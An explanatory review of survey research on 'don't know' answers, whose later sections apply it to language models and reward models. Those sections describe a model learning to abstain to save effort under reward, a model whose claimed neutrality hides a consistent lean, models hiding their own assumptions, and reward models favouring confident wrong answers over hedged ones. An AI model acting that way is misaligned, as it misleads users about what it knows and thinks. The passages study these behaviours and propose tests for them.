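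In the second study, researchers asked people how they would vote on a public program that would cost them money, and varied the price. With a no-opinion option, "don't know" responses rose from 4.7% to 17.2%. People with little education were more likely to choose that option, as were people who voted by secret ballot rather than telling the interviewer their vote.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues also used the varying price to check the quality of answers. People who have thought about a program should be less willing to support it when it costs more, while random answers should not depend on the price. If a "don't know" option removes random answers, support should therefore fall more steeply as the price rises. They found no steeper fall when the option was offered.

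In the third study, "don't know" responses rose from 6% to 29%. People were more likely to choose the option when the question came late in the interview, and when they said they had put little effort into their answers. Both patterns would be expected if people used "don't know" to save effort, and they are the most direct evidence for Krosnick's view in the three studies.

### Asking people again

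In 1993, Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg used a Swedish survey that asked the same people three questions about nuclear power. The first question offered a no-opinion option, and 15% chose it. The other two came later in the interview and did not offer that option, and only 3% and 4% of the sample failed to answer them. Most of the people who had said they had no opinion therefore gave one later.

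Gilljam and Granberg then checked whether these later answers meant anything. The correlation between the other two answers was .82 among people who had answered the first question and .41 among those who had said they had no opinion. The researchers also compared the answers with votes in a referendum on nuclear power. The later answers correctly predicted 94% of the votes of people who had given an opinion from the start and 76% of the votes of those who had not.

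Both results fall about halfway between what real opinions and guesses would produce. If some of the people who first chose "no opinion" answered like everyone else and the rest guessed, a correlation of .41 suggests that about half had real opinions. If guesses match the vote 50% of the time and real opinions match it 94% of the time, the 76% match in the votes implies that about six in ten had real opinions. That estimate falls to just under half if one side was popular enough for a blind guess to be right 60% of the time.

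Like Converse's model, this split leaves out people who leaned one way without being sure, and they would also produce figures in the middle. But the votes are harder to dismiss than the consistency scores in Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues' first study, because people cast them outside the interview, on a ballot with its own wording. Many people who said they had no opinion on nuclear power must have had at least a leaning that later affected how they voted.

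This doesn't prove that they were saving effort. They may have understood "no opinion" to mean "no opinion firm enough to report", which would be an honest answer from someone with a slight preference. Under Graham's threshold model, they would likewise have some basis for an answer but too little confidence to give one. To show that saving effort was the cause, researchers need evidence that equally knowledgeable people say "don't know" more often when they are less willing to work.

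### Effort or ignorance

Education is a poor guide to which explanation is right. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues used it as a measure of cognitive skill, and in the theory people with less skill satisfice more because thinking takes them more effort. But people with less education also know less about politics on average, so they may choose "don't know" because they have no opinion on the program, as the honest-report view holds.

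The secret ballot has a similar problem, because privacy should increase "don't know" responses on both Krosnick's account and Converse's. On Krosnick's account, people who answer in private feel less accountable and so make less effort. Converse thought that people invent opinions partly to hide their ignorance from the interviewer. If so, they should find it easier to admit that they have no opinion when the interviewer can't see what they mark.

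Self-reported effort is ambiguous too. People who have never heard of an issue have little to think about, so they may finish quickly and truthfully report little effort. In that case, having no opinion caused both the low effort and the "don't know" answer, whereas Krosnick's theory says the low effort caused the answer.

Of the findings in the three studies, the effect of question position is the hardest to explain on the honest-report view. People do not lose their opinions during an interview, so a rise in "don't know" answers toward the end is good evidence of fatigue, provided that the later questions are not simply harder or more obscure. The rise shows that some "don't know" answers save effort, but not what proportion of them do.

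How much we can conclude from the finding that the option brought no gain in quality depends on how large a gain the experiments could have detected. In the second study's price test, for example, suppose a higher price lowers support by 20 percentage points among people with real opinions. About 95% of the sample vote when there is no no-opinion option, compared with about 83% when there is one. If all the additional voters choose at random, the higher price will lower support by about 17 points without the option, instead of 20 with it. A survey would need tens of thousands of respondents to detect that difference reliably, so the price test would probably have found no difference even if every additional voter had been guessing.

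The first study is more informative because the simulation shows how much random answers would have lowered the figure. A drop from .73 to .59 is far easier to detect than a change from 20 points to 17. Even so, both .70 and .73 have sampling error, so the estimate of the random share, "about a fifth", could be much too high or too low.

The data are also old, from telephone and face-to-face surveys conducted between about 1989 and 1999. When a survey leaves out "don't know", respondents can still tell an interviewer that they have no answer, and 4.7% did so in the second study and 6% in the third. The people with the least to report could therefore remove themselves from the sample. Online respondents almost never skip a question on their own initiative, as Elkjær and Wlezien found when they challenged Krosnick's conclusion. Dropping the option from a web form therefore puts more pressure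 on people to answer than dropping it from an interviewer's script, and the additional answers may be worse.

### What 141 articles found

Satisficing became one of the most popular ideas in survey research. Roberts and colleagues found 951 English-language journal articles from 1987 to 2015 that used the idea or cited the original papers. They narrowed these to 141 that reported new evidence on whether answers were worse under conditions that should encourage satisficing.

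The theory does fairly well in their count. Of the 38 articles that looked at "don't know" responses or no-opinion options, 24 reported at least one effect in the direction the theory predicts, and 8 reported an effect in the opposite direction. Support was much weaker for some other supposed signs of satisficing. Of the 37 articles that looked at giving every item the same rating, 15 agreed with the theory and 12 contradicted it.

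These numbers are weaker evidence about why people answer "don't know" than they may appear. For instance, an article counted as support for the theory if it found more "don't know" responses among people with less ability, but the honest-report view also predicts that result. Roberts and colleagues add that journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect, and that some of the research they reviewed wasn't designed to test the theory.

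Studies of motivation should separate the two accounts better. Of the 57 articles that measured motivation, 39 found a significant effect on some form of response quality. But the most common measure, used in 15 of them, was whether the topic was personally important to the respondent. People are less likely to have formed opinions on topics that don't matter to them, so this measure mixes up motivation and knowledge, just as education mixes up ability and knowledge. Only eight articles looked at whether people felt accountable for their answers, and only four at payments or other incentives. These are cleaner tests because a payment, for example, can make people try harder without teaching them anything about the topic. When two of the reviewers read the same article, they disagreed a third of the time about whether it had measured motivation.

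The multiplication in Krosnick's formula has less support than the separate effects do. Sixty-four of the articles studied more than one of the three factors, so they could have tested how the factors combine. Only 32 reported a significant interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depended on the level of another. For some of the others, researchers may have tested for interactions, found none and not reported the result. But interactions are harder to detect than simple effects, so these counts don't refute the formula. Support for the claim that boredom most harms the answers of less able respondents is still uncertain.

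Roberts and colleagues' most serious criticism is that researchers rarely conclude the theory is wrong when its predictions fail. They usually conclude instead that the people surveyed were not satisficing. Few studies measure satisficing directly, and most infer it from the same response patterns it is supposed to explain. The reviewers saw "little appetite for formal attempts to test or falsify the theory."

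Later work also casts doubt on the idea that some people are satisficers by nature. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* (2022) examined whether people of a given age or education level showed the same poor answering habits in different surveys. The results varied by survey and by habit. The researchers concluded that the survey and its questions may matter more than the respondent's cognitive ability. Krosnick's theory allows for this, since task difficulty is one of its three factors, but the finding weakens the argument from education.

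### Prompts and online experiments

Survey designers can also test the theory by politely asking people who say "don't know" to try again. If they said it to save effort, many of them should then give a good answer. If they have no answer, they should either say "don't know" again or give a poor answer.

People do give more answers when asked again. In *Handling Do-Not-Know Answers*, De Leeuw, Hox and Boevé (2016) tested several designs in a Dutch online panel and got the least missing data when they left out the "don't know" option, let people skip questions, and politely followed up when someone skipped one. This design imitates a human interviewer, who doesn't offer "don't know" but accepts it after asking once more.

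Getting more answers is useful only if the answers are good. Kuha, Butt and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Probing "Don't Know" Responses on Measurement Quality and Nonresponse*, compared surveys with and without a follow-up question. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of the follow-up from real differences between people who needed it and people who didn't. The follow-up cut "don't know" responses by about half, but the answers it produced were often weak measures of what the questions were about, especially for attitudes. This goes against Krosnick's view, at least for the people whom a single follow-up persuades to answer. If these people had held back opinions only to save effort, their answers should have been about as good as anyone else's.

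For *The Effects of Interactive Requests on the Quantity and Quality of Survey Responses*, Ghassim (2025) ran a much larger online experiment, with 32,319 people in ten countries. Half of them saw a request to answer whenever they tried to skip a question. On four of the six questions, the request prevented about a fifth of non-answers. Among people who had no "don't know" option, it prevented between 10% and 47%, depending on the question. When people were asked where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters, the share of correct answers was about the same with and without requests. Ghassim took this as a sign that prompted answers are as good as unprompted ones.

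The experiment can't support that conclusion. Few people skipped questions in the first place, so the requests changed the behavior of fewer than one respondent in a hundred. If half of all answers were correct and the requests added 0.8 answers per hundred people, all of them wrong, the share correct would fall only from 50% to 49.6%. The result would therefore have looked the same whether the prompted answers were excellent or worthless.

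The same survey also tested a "don't know" option, which changed far more answers. Ghassim's *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses* reports that the option increased non-answers more when questions demanded more thought, and most of all on knowledge questions. The option lowered the share of all respondents who answered correctly, but raised the share of correct answers among those who gave an answer.

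The first of these findings could mean that some people who knew the answer chose "don't know", but it could also be due to fewer lucky guesses. Suppose 40 of 100 people know the answer to a question with four choices. Without a "don't know" option, the other 60 guess and 15 of them are right, so 55 people get it right. If the option is offered and 40 of the 60 take it, the remaining 20 guess and 5 are right. The number of correct answers falls from 55 to 45, although nobody who knew the answer chose "don't know". The share correct among those who answer rises from 55% to 75%.

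Ghassim reads the results as evidence that the option discourages guessing and cheating, such as looking the answer up. Ghassim concludes that "don't know" options cause some satisficing but do more good as questions become more demanding. A simple reading of Krosnick's theory suggests almost the reverse, because harder questions should produce more satisficing and the option should therefore do the most harm there. Ghassim's results suggest that on the hardest questions, the people who choose the option mostly don't have the answer.

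This may depend on what makes a question hard. Effort can help with integration, the step where people form an opinion from things they already know. Someone who has never compared two tax plans but knows roughly what each one does can reach a view by thinking about it. Thinking may also help someone remember where the IMF has its headquarters if they once knew, but not if they never learned it. Krosnick's evidence comes from opinion questions, while the best evidence for honest reporting comes from factual questions, where people who said "don't know" guessed no better than chance.

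### What saving effort would mean for a model

In a language model, the closest equivalent to saving effort is a habit that training has rewarded, since a model doesn't get tired toward the end of a conversation as a respondent does in an interview. "I don't know" is a short reply that suits any question, and a model can give it without working anything out. If this reply earns almost as much reward as a correct answer, training can teach the model to give it instead of working out an answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.9 for an abstention, the answer threshold is 0.9, so a model that applies it perfectly will abstain even on questions it would get right four times out of five.

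This view leads to two predictions. First, a model required to answer after abstaining should be right much more often than chance. The honest-report view in its simple form predicts accuracy near chance, and a cautious model's accuracy would fall in between.

The answer threshold helps distinguish caution from saving effort. If a model's threshold is 0.5 and it judges its own chances well, then when it is forced to answer questions it abstained on, it should be right less than half the time, because it would already have answered the questions it had a better chance on. If it is right 70% of the time instead, answering those questions would have earned it more reward on average than abstaining did. It may have misjudged its chances, or it may have learned to abstain on certain kinds of question without making much use of what it knew. Either way, its "I don't know" would be a poor guide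 to whether it had the answer.

The second prediction is that models should abstain more whenever developers offer the option or reward it more. This alone is a weak test, because an honest model should also abstain more when the reward for abstaining rises. A better test is which questions the model gives up. Suppose a developer who has rewarded only correct answers starts giving a quarter of a point for abstaining, which raises the confidence threshold for answering from 0 to 0.25. A model that abstains because of low confidence should give up only questions on which it has less than a 25% chance of being right, while a model that abstains to save effort will also give up questions it would usually have answered correctly.

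How a researcher forces an answer will affect the result. Strong satisficers who lose the "don't know" option may pick an answer at random, and a model told to reply with a single letter may likewise guess without using everything it knows. Its low accuracy would then look like ignorance. A fairer test would ask for a best guess twice, once immediately and once after the model has had room to reason. Reasoning should make little difference on a question like Kalai's birthday, but it could make a large difference on an arithmetic problem with several steps. If a model abstains on such a problem but solves it when told to work it through, its "don't know" saved effort in much the sense that Krosnick meant.

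## The view that "don't know" can hide an opinion or a guess

People may also say "don't know" when they have an opinion, or at least a good guess, and would rather not give it. Someone who opposes a policy may worry that the interviewer will think them a bigot, and someone who is fairly sure of a fact may not want to risk being wrong. This view differs from the honest-report view, which holds that people who say "don't know" have no answer, and from Krosnick's view, which holds that they haven't bothered to work one out.

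Hidden opinions could bias a poll more than ignorance or laziness. If people on one side of an issue say "don't know" to hide their opinion more often than people on the other, the poll will overstate support for the other side. The balance among those who answer is still about right when both sides say "don't know" equally often.

### Berinsky's missing opponents of school integration

In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, Berinsky (1999) looked for hidden opinions in the 1992 National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of American voters. Interviewers asked whether the federal government should make sure that black and white children go to the same schools, or stay out of the matter. They first asked whether people had been concerned enough about the issue to favor a side, and 35.3% of the sample took no side. Among those who took one, 49.4% supported government action.

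Nobody recorded what the silent third thought, so Berinsky estimated it with a selection model, which describes two decisions at once. Each person has some inclination to answer, $A$, and some inclination to support integration, $S$:

$$A = (\text{measured reasons to answer}) + u$$

$$S = (\text{measured reasons to support}) + e$$

People answer if $A$ is above zero, and they support integration if $S$ is above zero. The terms $u$ and $e$ stand for the relevant factors the survey did not measure, and the model estimates the correlation between them, $\rho$. If $\rho$ is zero, silent people have the same opinions as people with similar characteristics who answered. If $\rho$ is positive, the unmeasured factors that lead people to answer also lead them to support integration, so silent people are more opposed to it than similar people who answered.

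The model can estimate $\rho$ without knowing what people who don't answer think, because some people answer even though they were unlikely to. Someone who knows little about politics and rarely discusses it is unlikely to answer, so if they do, their $u$ is probably high. If the people who answer despite being unlikely to also support integration more than their other characteristics predict, their $e$ is probably high too.

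Berinsky estimated $\rho$ at 0.75, with a standard error of 0.22. Correcting for it lowered estimated support among the whole sample from 49.4% to 35.9%. Berinsky found the same pattern in the 1990 and 1994 surveys, and in answers about government intervention in hiring.

The corrected estimate of 35.9% support implies that about 11% of the people who didn't take a side supported integration and nearly nine in ten opposed it, even though most of them said they weren't concerned enough to favor a side. The 64.7% who did take a side contributed about 32 percentage points of support (49.4% of 64.7%), so the others can have contributed only about 4.

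It also depends on assumptions that researchers cannot check with the survey data. The model assumes that $u$ and $e$ follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, and that certain characteristics affect whether people answer but have no direct effect on their opinion. For these characteristics, Berinsky used political knowledge, how often people discussed politics, and how hard they were to reach for an interview. If discussing politics often also changes what people think about integration, the estimate of $\rho$ could be wrong.

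Even a correct estimate would not show that people were afraid to speak. Berinsky infers the fear from the subject, and adds that some opponents may have had legitimate objections that they feared would sound racist. But people who care little about integration can truthfully say so, and might well reply, if pressed, that the government should stay out of it. They would produce a positive $\rho$ without hiding anything. People interviewed by a black interviewer expressed more support for integration, but they were not significantly less likely to answer. If fear of looking racist was causing the "don't know" responses, black interviewers should probably have heard more of them. The estimated effect on answering is imprecise, however, so this is weak evidence.

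### A check against an election

Berinsky's best evidence comes from an election, where a poll could be compared with the actual vote. In 1989 David Dinkins, who was black, ran for mayor of New York against Rudolph Giuliani, who was white. In a poll that ended the day before the election, 45.9% supported Dinkins, 35.4% supported Giuliani and 14% were undecided. Dinkins therefore had 56.4% of the support for the two main candidates, but he got only 51.2% of their combined vote.

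Berinsky applied the same kind of model to the poll. The model predicted 55.3% for Dinkins without the correction and 51.8% with it. The corrected figure was very close to the result. The correction lowered the estimate partly because older and Jewish voters were less likely to name a candidate and leaned further toward Giuliani once the model accounted for this.

If undecided voters alone caused the poll's error, about four in five of them must have voted for Giuliani. That is possible, but some people may also have told the pollster they supported Dinkins and then voted for Giuliani, which would be a false answer rather than a hidden one. The poll also covered registered voters, not all of whom vote. The correction could therefore have reached the right total partly for the wrong reasons, and one election isn't enough to tell. Still, the election is much better evidence than the school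 question alone, which had no result to compare with.

Berinsky's 2004 book *Silent Voices* extended the work to social welfare policy and the Vietnam War, and called the loss of views from people who say "don't know" "exclusion bias". Berinsky had argued in a 2002 article that poorer people, who have most reason to support government programs, find it harder to turn their interests into a clear opinion and so say "don't know" more often, which makes polls overstate opposition to welfare spending. In this account people aren't hiding their views, but hiding them would bias the polls in the same way. A selection model can therefore suggest which way the missing opinions lean, but finding out why they are missing takes other evidence.

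### Knowing less or guessing less

Factual questions carry a different social risk, which is being wrong. In *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (1999), Mondak objected to the usual knowledge score, a count of correct answers. This score treats "don't know" and a wrong answer alike, as an absence of knowledge, and it measures willingness to guess as well as knowledge. Mondak argued that cautious people get less credit than people who are more willing to guess.

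Suppose two people take a ten-question test with four choices per question, and each knows five of the answers. The first person says "don't know" to the remaining five and scores 5. The other person guesses and scores 6.25 on average. If both can rule out two of the four choices on the questions they are unsure of, the guesser's average rises to 7.5, while the first person still scores 5.

A survey takes nothing off for wrong answers, so the answer threshold is zero, and anyone who wants the highest score should always guess. People who don't guess must attach some cost of their own to being wrong. If a correct answer is worth 1 to them, "don't know" is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs them $d$, their threshold is

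$$p^* = \frac{0-(-d)}{1-(-d)} = \frac{d}{1+d}.$$

Someone who hardly minds being wrong, with $d=0.1$, will answer when they are only 10% sure, but someone who minds a wrong answer as much as they enjoy a right one, with $d=1$, needs to be 50% sure. If both are 30% sure, the first person answers and the second says "don't know".

This matters most when whole groups differ in their willingness to guess. Men usually score higher than women on tests of political knowledge. Lizotte and Sidman (2009), in *Explaining the Gender Gap in Political Knowledge*, pooled 11 American surveys and found that men gave "don't know" responses 14.8% of the time and women 23%. They attribute the difference to women's greater aversion to risk, which other researchers had found in many settings. Lizotte and Sidman then estimated knowledge with a model that allows for lucky guesses. In its standard form, the probability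 that someone with knowledge $\theta$ gets a question right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{-k(\theta - b)}},$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty, $k$ is how sharply it separates people who know more from people who know less, and $g$ is the chance that someone who knows nothing gets it right anyway. Allowing for guessing reduced the gap between men and women by about 36%. If that estimate is right, reluctance to guess explains a good part of the gap, but nearly two-thirds of it has some other cause.

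The gender difference in "don't know" answers also appears among experts. Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, describes six polls of scholars in that field, most of whom have doctorates in political science. Across 43 questions, women said "don't know" more often than men. Some of this difference could be because men and women specialize in different topics.

### Taking away the "don't know" option

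Financial knowledge has a similar gap, and an experiment lets researchers separate guessing from hidden knowledge. The Federal Reserve (2024) analyzed a 2021 survey of American households that asked three standard questions about interest, inflation and the risk of putting money in a single company's shares. Only some people were given a "don't know" option. Among them, 52% of men and 34% of women got the risk question right, compared with 85% of men and 84% of women who didn't have the option.

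Removing the "don't know" option narrows the gap between men and women even if everyone who would have chosen it knows nothing, so the narrowing alone doesn't show that women had known the answer. According to the Federal Reserve, men and women generally give wrong answers at about the same rate, so the gap in correct answers is roughly the gap in "don't know" responses. If everyone who would have said "don't know" guesses at random among $m$ choices, about one in $m$ of them will be right. Because more women than men would have said "don't know", more women gain from guessing, and the gap shrinks to $1-1/m$ of its former size. In their standard versions, the interest and inflation questions have three choices besides "don't know", and the risk question is true or false, so guessing alone would shrink the gap to two-thirds of its former size on the first two and to half on the third. These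 expected gaps can be compared with the ones the Federal Reserve found.

| Question | Men's lead with a "don't know" option | Expected lead without it, if don't-knows guess at random | Actual lead without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 10 points | 7 points | 6 points |
| Inflation | 15 points | 10 points | 7 points |
| Risk | 18 points | 9 points | 1 point |

Random guessing accounts for nearly all of the change on the interest question, so there is little sign of hidden knowledge there. It accounts for only about half of the change on the risk question. Women's correct answers to that question rose by 50 percentage points, but if the 66% of women who had not been answering correctly had all flipped coins, the rise would have been only 33 points. Men's rise of 33 points was also more than coin flips could produce. Many men and women who would have said "don't know" must have leaned toward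 the right answer.

Someone who has never owned shares can suspect that putting everything into one company is dangerous, even if they don't strictly know it. If they answer "don't know", the answer hides a good guess, which researchers might or might not want to count as knowledge.

Future of Good's *Women’s financial literacy scores show lack of confidence, not knowledge* reports a larger estimate from an experiment with 6,000 men and women. One group could not say "don't know" and another was paid for correct answers. The researchers attributed two-thirds of the gender gap across five financial questions to differences in how people use "don't know". The Federal Reserve figures suggest that any such percentage depends heavily on which questions are asked.

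### Jessee's reply

If people who say "don't know" often have partial knowledge, as Mondak argues, they should know more about politics in general than people who answer incorrectly, though less than people who answer correctly. Converse had instead ranked "don't know" below a wrong answer.

Jessee tested this with a model that estimates how much people know from their answers to a whole set of questions, and relates that estimate to their chances of answering each question correctly, incorrectly or with "don't know". "Don't know" responses reflected less knowledge than wrong answers, as Converse had assumed. This held for both high and low scorers on each of the five most widely used personality measures. If timid people often said "don't know" to avoid guessing, the response should have meant something different from them than from bold people.

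This agrees with the experiment by Sturgis, Allum and Smith, in which people who had said "don't know" to political questions guessed no better than chance. Together, the two results are strong evidence against the idea that the public knows a lot more about politics than it admits. They are weaker evidence against Mondak's complaint about comparing groups, because one group may still need to be somewhat surer than another before it will answer, even if "don't know" reflects less knowledge on average.

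The financial results probably look different because of the type of question. A cautious person who never learned who holds an office has little basis for a guess, but may still be able to make a good guess about the risk of a single company's shares.

### Don't-knows in the middle of the scale

People can also hide that they have no opinion. Many surveys use a five-point scale with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle, and analysts normally treat that answer as a moderate opinion. In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked the people who chose it what they meant.

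In spring 2008, interviewers from the polling firm Ipsos MORI visited 3,113 people across Britain. They asked each person one of three questions, chosen at random: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweighed the dangers. "Don't know" was not on the printed card, but interviewers recorded it if people said it. They then asked anyone who chose the middle answer whether they didn't really have an opinion, had one "right in the middle", or neither. People who said neither explained in their own words, and coders classified their explanations.

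In the follow-up, most of the middle answers turned out to be don't-knows, with shares of 69% for genetically modified food, 79% for the European Commission and 84% for nanotechnology. People with a neutral opinion gave 26%, 18% and 13% of the middle answers, respectively. On the European Commission, 30% of the sample had originally chosen the middle and 29% had said "don't know". After the follow-up, about 5% were neutral and just over half had no opinion.

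Sturgis, Roberts and Smith think people were saving face. They expected this to be most common among people who feel they ought to have an opinion, and the data clearly fit that expectation on two of the three questions. Among people with no opinion of the European Commission, 36% of those with no interest in politics had chosen the middle answer, compared with 56% of those who were fairly or very interested. For genetically modified food, the corresponding figures by interest in science were 33% and 64%. Krosnick's theory implies the reverse, since people who are interested in a subject should be more willing to think about it.

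People may have chosen the middle answer only because "don't know" wasn't on the card they were shown. To test this, the researchers put the questions about the European Commission and genetically modified food to a new sample and printed "don't know" on the card for a random half. On the European Commission, this raised "don't know" responses from 24% to 31%, but about a quarter of people chose the middle answer with either card, and about three-quarters or more of them had no opinion. The results for the middle answer on genetically modified food were similar.

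But embarrassment can't have been very strong if people admitted they had no opinion as soon as the interviewer asked. Some may have thought the middle answer was correct. As Sturgis, Roberts and Smith point out, someone with no view of the European Commission is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with it. The researchers picked obscure topics to find enough people without opinions, and they expect fewer hidden don't-knows on familiar issues.

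Hidden don't-knows are a problem for the analyst whatever people's motives are. In the original data, men were significantly more satisfied with the European Commission than women were. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed the hidden don't-knows, but this also cut the sample from 735 to 479, which makes any difference harder to detect.

### What hiding would mean for a model

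Training can give a language model habits that look like tact, even though the model has no reputation to protect. Suppose raters are evenly divided on a political question. Each rater prefers an answer that takes their own side over a neutral one 60% of the time, and a neutral answer over one that takes the other side 90% of the time. An answer that takes either side will beat a neutral one in 35% of comparisons, the average of 60% and 10%. Training on these comparisons will therefore push the model toward the neutral answer, whichever side it would otherwise take.

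A model trained to abstain might reply that it has no opinion on abortion, or that people disagree. If it has been trained not to take sides, this reply is a refusal rather than an abstention. The reply also doesn't show how the model would answer if it had to choose.

Researchers can test whether a model's neutral reply hides an opinion by asking indirectly. They might require the model to pick one of two statements, or ask it to grade equally good essays from each side. They would need to reverse the wording and the order of the choices, because a model that always picks the first option isn't favoring a side of the issue. If the model still favors one side across many versions, its neutral reply hid a consistent lean.

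Such a lean could come from the training text, if one side's arguments were more common there, or from the raters' preferences, without being an opinion in the human sense. People also leaned to one side on the Monetary Control Act without having an opinion on it. A model that says "I have no personal opinions" may therefore be right, even though its answers favor one side. The lean still matters to users, who may get slanted advice from a model that calls itself neutral.

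If this view is right, how often a model abstains on factual questions will change with the topic or the audience even when its knowledge stays the same. To test this, researchers could ask a model the same medical questions twice, describing the user once as a doctor and once as a member of the public, and then ask for a best guess wherever it abstained. Suppose it abstains on 10% of questions from the doctor and 30% from the public, but its accuracy with guesses included is 80% for both. Then the extra abstentions cannot be due to missing knowledge. They might still be sensible, because a doctor is more likely to notice a wrong answer, but members of the public would be wrong to conclude that the model had nothing to tell them.

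The way a question is put can also change how often a model abstains, which complicates such tests. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 lists of people's preferences and asked questions about them, only some of which could be answered from the lists. The researchers changed the format of the questions, but the available information stayed the same because everything relevant was in the prompt.

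When a question was unanswerable but the prompt didn't mention that possibility, the models rarely abstained, and in several settings they almost never did. They abstained on more of these questions when "not enough information to decide" was among the listed choices. But on one type of question, offering this choice also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick it when the answer did follow from the information given. A social motive is unlikely, because the puzzles weren't sensitive. More abstention on a sensitive topic is therefore evidence of concealment only if the questions on other topics have the same format.

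Hosseini and colleagues found another kind of answer that, like the middle answer, can hide a "don't know." When asked which of two bundles of items someone would prefer, in cases the list did not settle, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when the other bundle had 20 items. They seldom mentioned that this rule was their own assumption. A user would see an ordinary answer, although the correct reply was that nobody could tell.

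A model could also hide ignorance behind a bland reply such as "the evidence is mixed." A follow-up question like the one in the British survey would be a poor test, because training also shapes the model's explanation of what it meant. A better test would use two sets of questions, one where experts find the evidence evenly balanced and another where they find that it clearly favors one side. A model that knows the evidence should say "mixed" much more often for the first set. If it says "mixed" equally often for both, it is presenting "don't know" as a finding about the evidence.

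## Whether raters reward or punish abstention

The people who rate a chatbot's answers help set its answer threshold, which affects how often it says "I don't know". Their ratings can push the threshold so low that the model guesses, or so high that it abstains when it could have answered.

Most of the evidence shows that ratings lead models to answer too often, but it combines ratings from two groups. Users report how satisfied they are with a reply, or which of two replies they prefer. Trained raters are paid to judge answers and follow a developer's written instructions about what makes a good one. The best-known cases where ratings led models to abstain more come from trained raters, and their instructions were probably a major reason.

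### Hedges in preference data

The early evidence is about hedging rather than full abstention. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT-3 models from different stages of training: one trained only to predict text, one also trained on example answers, and one trained with human feedback. The first two hedged more often than they expressed certainty ("I'm sure it's..."), while the third expressed certainty more often than it hedged.

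To find the cause, the researchers counted hedges and expressions of certainty in four datasets of comparisons used to train a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that lost a comparison and 4.47% of those that won. When a hedged text was compared with a plain one, it won 9% less often. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the losing texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters therefore penalized hedging slightly and didn't reward expressions of certainty.

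The hedges themselves may not have put raters off. Writers tend to hedge when they know less, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. Raters who judged only the facts could have produced the same small gap.

The reward model trained on these collections gives cleaner evidence. Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply was only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", with no city after it, so differences in answer quality can't explain the scores. Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

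By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 5.9 points predicts that raters will choose the plain version more than 99% of the time. In the actual comparisons, plain texts beat hedged ones by about 55 to 45, which corresponds to a lead of only about 0.2 points. The reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated a slight preference, perhaps partly because replies that stop before the answer look very different from the texts it was trained on. But a language model in training gets its reward from the reward model, so the exaggeration can do as much damage as a real preference.

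People used hedges well when they had a reason to. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI agent's answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on answers stated plainly or with certainty nearly 90% of the time, and chose to look up hedged ones about 90% of the time. In a second version, a new group gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost a point for relying on a wrong one. When the agent hedged only on its wrong answers, this group made the right choice 97% of the time. A rater who compares two answers loses no points by trusting the wrong one, so hedges are less useful to that rater.

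### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, before and after training with human feedback. The ratings were spread out before the training but clustered at the top of the scale afterwards.

The researchers suspected the reward models, and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of questions that each come with a better and a worse response. They made two copies of a response that differed only in an added line stating a confidence level, which was a random number from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher score, for both the better responses and the worse ones. When the researchers put a low number on the better response and a high number on the worse one, the worse response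 got the higher score much more often than it had without the numbers.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. One trains the reward model further, on copies like those in the test, so that it scores high confidence above low confidence for the better response and the reverse for the worse one. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the language model is training:

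$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points to its reward. If it scores one point below average, the same statement subtracts 0.8 points from the reward, while stating a confidence of 0.1 adds 0.8. A model can now earn reward by stating low confidence in a poor answer.

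Both corrections improved calibration, bringing models' stated confidence closer to how often they were right. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the first correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points in one model and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

But neither correction checks whether an answer is true. The first relies on which response won the original comparison, and the second on the reward model's own score. If a fluent but wrong answer scores above average, the formula rewards the model more for expressing confidence in it. The corrections can remove a bias against low confidence scores, but they can't make up for raters who miss mistakes.

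### The 2026 retest

Reward models have improved a good deal since then, so the bias might have disappeared. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model on RewardBench 2 at the time. The study took questions with known answers from four test sets and added the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." to some of the answers.

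They reasoned that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. All five reward models instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues also tested a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, and calculates the score from that list. The researchers averaged these lists over many hedged answers, did the same for direct answers with the same content, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every answer before the model scored it:

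$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

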